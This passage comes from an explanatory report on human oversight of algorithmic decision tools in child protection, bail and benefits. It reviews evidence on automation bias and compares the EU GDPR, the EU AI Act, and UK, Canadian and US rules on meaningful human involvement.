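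Whether the extra investigations of white families were justified depends on what those investigations found. Rittenhouse and colleagues count a referral as a missed case if the county closed it and a removal followed within six months. Missed cases fell from 1.50 to 1.17 percent of referrals of white families and from 3.02 to 2.70 percent of those of Black families. The researchers stress that the proportional fall was larger for white families (22 percent against 11), but both groups had about 3 fewer missed cases per 1,000 referrals. Investigations that confirmed no allegation fell by 18 percent in both groups.

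Among the highest-scoring families, however, more investigations ended without a child being removed. Rittenhouse and colleagues think this drawback is probably smaller than the benefit of catching more severe cases, since a family may receive useful services without losing a child. That is plausible, but they have no measure of how an unnecessary investigation affects a family. Removal is also an imperfect sign of a missed case, because it depends on later decisions by the agency and a court.

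The before-and-after comparison may also reflect changes other than the tool. The researchers knew of no other change in procedure connected with the launch, but the county made several four months later, when it fully implemented the tool. If these changes affected Black and white families differently, the estimate of the tool's effect would include part of theirs. Two of the researchers helped to build the tool, still work with the county, and have interests in a company that sells data analysis. They disclose these ties, which are no reason to dismiss the results, but an independent replication would be valuable.

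The four studies of child protection measured different things:

| County | Comparison | Change in decisions | Change for children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado trial county | Random access, by household | Same investigation rate, different children | Fewer injury admissions |
| Northampton | Random access | More placements and services at the highest risk | Fewer later referrals |
| Douglas | Random access, by team and day | Slightly more investigations at high risk | Too few cases to tell |
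| Allegheny | Before and after launch | Smaller racial gaps | Fewer missed cases, judged by later removals |

### Judges and laboratory experiments

The evidence from courts is less favourable. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2022), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation. Courts can observe pretrial misconduct only among defendants who are released, so the researchers used the near-random assignment of cases to judges to estimate what detained defendants would have done if released. About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of them did no better than if they had overridden it at random.

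The other 10 percent of judges did better than the algorithm. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that it lacked and to react less to striking details of a case. Banning overrides would improve most judges' decisions but make these judges' decisions worse. A court might do better to find out who these judges are and what they notice.

In Dane County, Wisconsin, Imai and colleagues randomised whether a judge saw a pretrial risk assessment. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2023) reports little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on defendants' later behaviour. *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2024), a further analysis of the trial by Ben-Michael and colleagues, found that the assessment did not significantly improve the judge's decisions about cash bail, and that the tool alone would have done worse than the judge with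 or without it. This is the reverse of the Los Angeles result. Grimon and Mills point out that the trial covered only one judge, who may not be typical.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI system did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks. Combinations tended to do better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger.

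Complementarity is therefore not the usual result, and an agency should not expect it just because a person makes the final decision. But the average across experiments is a poor guide to any particular office. People have little to add when an experiment gives them only the material the AI has already used, whereas a child-protection team hears an allegation that is not in the tool's data. Researchers could also score people in the experiments against known answers, while the Colorado comparison with the tool alone depends on assumptions.

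### Private information and group discussion

The Colorado tool condensed years of records but left out the new allegation. Staff knew this, so they could contribute their own assessment of it. Grimon and Mills suggest that agencies might deliberately keep some information out of a tool so that staff remain aware of their own expertise.

The trial did not test this idea, because every team with access had the same tool. Leaving out useful information also makes a tool less accurate, which matters if staff sometimes defer to it. Most of the benefit might come from telling workers plainly what information the tool lacks, and an agency can do that without withholding anything from the tool.

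Information that only the worker has helps only if it is relevant. A bail judge learns things in court that no algorithm records, such as how a defendant speaks and dresses, and some of these may mislead. Angelova and her co-authors found poor overrides, which suggest that many judges could not tell useful details from merely vivid ones.

Discussion might help with this, because a colleague can ask why a detail matters. The Colorado teams had to reach a unanimous decision. In larger teams, some disparities narrowed more and the tool seemed to reduce harm more, though the difference in harm was not statistically significant. But the county did not assign team sizes at random, and no worker in the trial decided alone. Northampton's results suggest that a score can help when a supervisor makes the decision, so a team may be useful but not essential.

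## What the law requires of the human decision-maker

European data protection law applies special rules to significant decisions that a machine makes alone. Those rules stop applying once a person takes a real part in the decision, even if that person's judgment is poor. This legal test differs from the one used in trials, which measure how well people decide when they are given a score. An agency can therefore have a legal reason to keep a clerk in the process even if the clerk improves nothing. To stop agencies from including clerks only for show, lawyers ask for "meaningful human involvement", which means that the person can affect the decision and does not merely confirm the machine's output.

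### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree. There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises it and provides safeguards. Public agencies mostly rely on the last. A parliament can allow software to decide benefit claims alone, as long as claimants can at least obtain human intervention, give their side and challenge the result. An explanatory recital adds that such a decision should not concern a child.

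In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) considered how the law applies when one organisation calculates a score and another acts on it. OQ, a German woman, was refused a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score but kept the inputs and their weights secret. It also argued that its business partners, not SCHUFA itself, made the contractual decisions.

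The CJEU disagreed. It held that Article 22 applies when there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. According to the German court that referred the case, a bank refused the loan "in almost all cases" if the score was too low. If the recipient "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision, which EU law prohibits unless an exception applies. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, people in OQ's position would have a gap in their legal protection. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it had made no decision, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

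A commentary on the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the ruling depended on a factual finding about what banks did. A case about public services could likewise depend on what staff do with a score. Suppose a regional data office scores benefit claims, and clerks in the towns refuse nearly every claim with a high score. The score may then be the decision, even though a clerk signs each refusal. The ruling applies less clearly where one agency both calculates and uses the score, because that agency can explain it and the gap that worried the judges does not arise.

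The Austrian court that ruled for the employment service AMS emphasised advisers' authority to override the algorithm, while the court in SCHUFA emphasised what banks did in practice. These approaches can lead to different conclusions about the same office, so an agency that has used its tool for years should not assume that a written right to override is enough to show that its staff make the decisions.

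### The EU's AI Act, which mostly does not apply yet

The EU's AI Act deals more directly with what the human decision-maker needs. It covers "high-risk" systems, including many that public bodies use for benefits, policing, asylum and the courts, whether or not a person makes the final decision.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the supplier of such a system to enable the people who oversee it to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse the output in any particular situation. The article requires a second person only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, where two people must separately confirm a match. National law can waive this requirement for police and border authorities.

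The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the agency's own duties. The agency must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It must also monitor how the system works, keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, and, outside law enforcement, tell people when a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them. A public body may not use a system that is missing from the EU's register.

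These two articles cover all three of Snow's principles to some extent, but they did not yet bind agencies in December 2026. They were due to apply to this group of systems from August 2026, until the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. Systems already in use by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, though public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The Act lists police tools that assess a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime, so Spanish police could have until 2030 if VioGén legally counts as AI and keeps its present design.

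The general duty on training applies now, in a weaker form. The same European Union amendment requires organisations to "take measures to support" their staff's understanding of AI, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Douglas County's three-hour course would probably have satisfied this duty, even though it left staff with misunderstandings.

Telling people about automation bias also does not necessarily prevent it. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that the Act puts too much of the duty to raise awareness on suppliers, who control neither the workload nor the office in which people use the system, and that this duty is hard to enforce. They ask whether the law should regulate the bias itself. Their criticism seems fair, because a caseworker can know that people over-rely on scores and still have no time to open the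 file.

### Britain's test since February 2026

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, meaning automated evaluation of the person. Ministers can also make regulations on which kinds of involvement count as meaningful.

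The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 (Leiu, 2026, *Automated decision-making*). A parallel rule for police and other law enforcement bodies, in the Data Protection Act 2018 under the heading *Automated individual decision-making*, took effect on the same day. Under that rule, only adverse effects on the person count.

In Britain, the consequences of failing the test have changed more than the test itself. The old rule prohibited significant automated decisions unless an exception applied. An agency may now generally make them, provided that it informs people and lets them comment, contest the decision and get a human to intervene. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. If a clerk at a British agency simply approves whatever the system produces, the agency may therefore only have to add these safeguards, while an EU agency in the same position may be acting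 unlawfully.

The Act leaves the definition of "meaningful" to guidance from the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). The ICO put its draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), out for consultation on 31 March. In *AI and recruitment*, the law firm Edwin Coe expected a final version later in the year, with a statutory code to follow. According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, the draft mainly requires that the person's involvement be active and genuine, come before the decision takes effect, and carry the authority to change the outcome. LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026) similarly advises local councils that review should be timely, competent and "more than a token gesture".

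The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The test for meaningful involvement is also poorly suited to newer writing tools. An asylum official who drafts her own decision clearly takes part in it, but the Act's wording does not cover whether she read the interview or only a generated summary.

### Canada and the United States

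According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, Canada's federal rules cover any system that "makes or supports decisions", including those where an officer has the final say. A department therefore cannot avoid the rules by having an officer sign off on the decision.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a department to assess a system's likely impact before launch, publish the result, and update it when the system changes. The assessment assigns the system one of four impact levels. As of April 2024, a human had to make the final decision at the two higher levels, while software could decide alone at the two lower ones. Departments also had to train staff to review and explain the system and to monitor its outcomes. Later that year, the Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive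 on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed amendments that kept the impact assessment.

A White House memorandum of April 2025 governs US federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on someone's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, train the people who operate them to interpret the output, provide suitable human oversight and keep monitoring performance. If they cannot reduce the risks properly, they must stop using the system. The memorandum does not bind states or counties, so it does not cover the Allegheny tool, Kentucky's bail courts or Nevada's appeals office.

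| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Who must be involved | What they must know | Can they depart from the output? | Must anyone measure what they do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | In force | A person, unless an exception applies | Not stated | Implied | No |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | High-risk duties start 2 December 2027 | People with competence, training, authority and support | The system's limits, its output and automation bias | Yes | No, only monitor the system |
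| UK Act of 2025 | In force since 5 February 2026 | Someone meaningfully involved, or safeguards for the person affected | Not stated in the Act | Yes, in the draft guidance | No |
| Canada's directive | In force | A human decision-maker at the two higher impact levels | How the system works | Yes, at those levels | No, only monitor outcomes |
| US memorandum | In force, federal agencies only | People able to oversee the system | How to interpret the output | Yes, as part of oversight | No, only monitor performance |

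The last column is the weak point because none of these rules expressly requires an agency to find out how heavily people rely on the tool. That reliance determines whether a European bank "draws strongly" on a score, whether a British clerk's involvement is meaningful, and whether an American system's output is a "principal basis" for a decision.

### A clerk with two minutes per case

Suppose a clerk in a benefits office handles 100 recommendations from a tool that predicts which claimants are no longer eligible. She spends two minutes on each, confirms 99 and changes one. She is allowed to override the tool without asking anyone.

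No agreement rate settles whether she decides, and the 99 percent also combines two kinds of recommendation. Suppose the tool recommended stopping 20 people's benefits and continuing the other 80. The finding in SCHUFA concerned what happened after a bad score, so the relevant number here is how many of the 20 lost their benefits. That number is 19 if her one change was to continue a benefit the tool recommended stopping, and 20 if it was to stop one the tool recommended continuing.

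The two minutes are more informative, but only when considered together with the file. Two minutes is plenty of time to check whether one payslip exceeds a limit. For a 30-page file, it is four seconds a page, and it would be hard to argue that she weighed anything.

If the files are long, her office would probably need a law authorising automated decisions under the GDPR, because her signature adds so little. In Britain, her involvement would probably not count as meaningful either, despite her authority to change the outcome, so the office would owe claimants the safeguards. The Canadian directive would apply whatever she did. If the system were at one of the higher levels, the office could say that a human made the final decision, and the directive sets no minimum time or override rate that would disprove this. A US federal office would find it difficult to deny that the output was a principal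 basis for her decisions.

The AI Act would be the easiest to satisfy on paper once it applies, because the clerk has authority and a course would provide the training. Her best argument would be that two minutes is not "the necessary support", but Article 26 also leaves the agency free to organise its own resources, and a regulator would have to decide how far that freedom goes.

If a decision-maker agrees with a tool 99 percent of the time, her office could test whether she is really deciding by adding 20 old cases with known errors to her queue, with no effect on the claimants. Catching 15 of them would suggest that she usually agrees because the tool is good, while catching only one would suggest that she defers to it.

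### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveys 41 such policies, which restrict decisions made solely by machines, insist that officials keep their discretion, or require human input to be meaningful. Green argues that all three approaches mistakenly assume a person can tell when the algorithm is wrong. He reviews research showing that people often cannot, even when given explanations.

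If that is right, oversight rules make matters worse, because they make governments more willing to use flawed algorithms. An agency might hesitate to let a flawed algorithm cut people's benefits. Once a clerk has to approve each cut, the same algorithm looks acceptable, though the clerk catches hardly any of its errors. The vendor can say its product only advises, the agency can say a human decided, and the blame may fall on the clerk.

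Green would move the burden from the clerk to the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to justify using one for that decision and show with evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with approval through a democratic process. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* made a similar proposal while the EU was still negotiating the Act. It cites the 2018 crash in which a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg in the United States. The car alerted its operator 0.2 seconds before the collision, too late for the operator to take over effectively. Article 14 as adopted requires suppliers to make effective oversight possible but does not expressly require agencies to test whether their own staff achieve it.

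### An experiment on oversight and discrimination

Researchers at the European Commission's own science service, the Joint Research Centre, have since produced some of the most relevant evidence for Green's view. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) tested whether human overseers prevent an AI system from discriminating. They recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. Some used a system that discriminated, and others used one programmed to be fair.

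In a study by EU Policy Lab (2025), participants were just as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Decisions made with the fair system showed less gender bias, but some remained, and participants' own prejudices still affected the outcome. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests before fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the system.

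The participants worked for businesses, so the result may not carry over to a benefits office. Public officials have different duties and may be more alert to discrimination, as the Dutch civil servants in Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's third study seem to have been. The task was also one that few people could do in any job, because discrimination is usually a pattern across many cases. If a system recommends 60 of 100 men and 50 of 100 equally qualified women, each recommendation can look reasonable, and someone who sees a dozen files has almost no chance of noticing the difference. The agency can find the pattern by counting, so it makes little sense to rely on individual overseers for this.

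### Replies to Green

People sometimes catch errors, as Allegheny's screeners did, and a score seems to have helped Colorado's teams. These results count against any claim that oversight always fails, but they are less of a problem for Green's proposal because both come from studies that checked what staff did. They also suggest that an agency would need to show, for example, that staff have information the tool lacks and time to use it.

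Another reply is that human oversight has purposes besides catching errors. A legal article on the AI Act, *Better Together?* (unrelated to the Colorado study of the same title), connects human oversight to fairness partly through accountability and empathy. A claimant about to lose her benefits may want someone to listen to her and answer for the decision, even if that person is no more accurate than the software. This is a good argument for giving her a person to talk to, but it does little to justify review by a clerk who has two minutes a case and never meets her.

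The most practical objection to Green's proposal is cost. If the law required a trial like Colorado's before adoption, most small agencies could never adopt even a good tool. Nobody asks them for similar proof that their present decisions are sound. But the proposal does not have to mean a full trial of outcomes. An agency could instead test whether staff catch planted errors, which takes only a few days of staff time. It could run the test before launch, publish the result, and repeat the test once staff are used to the tool, when they may be checking less closely.
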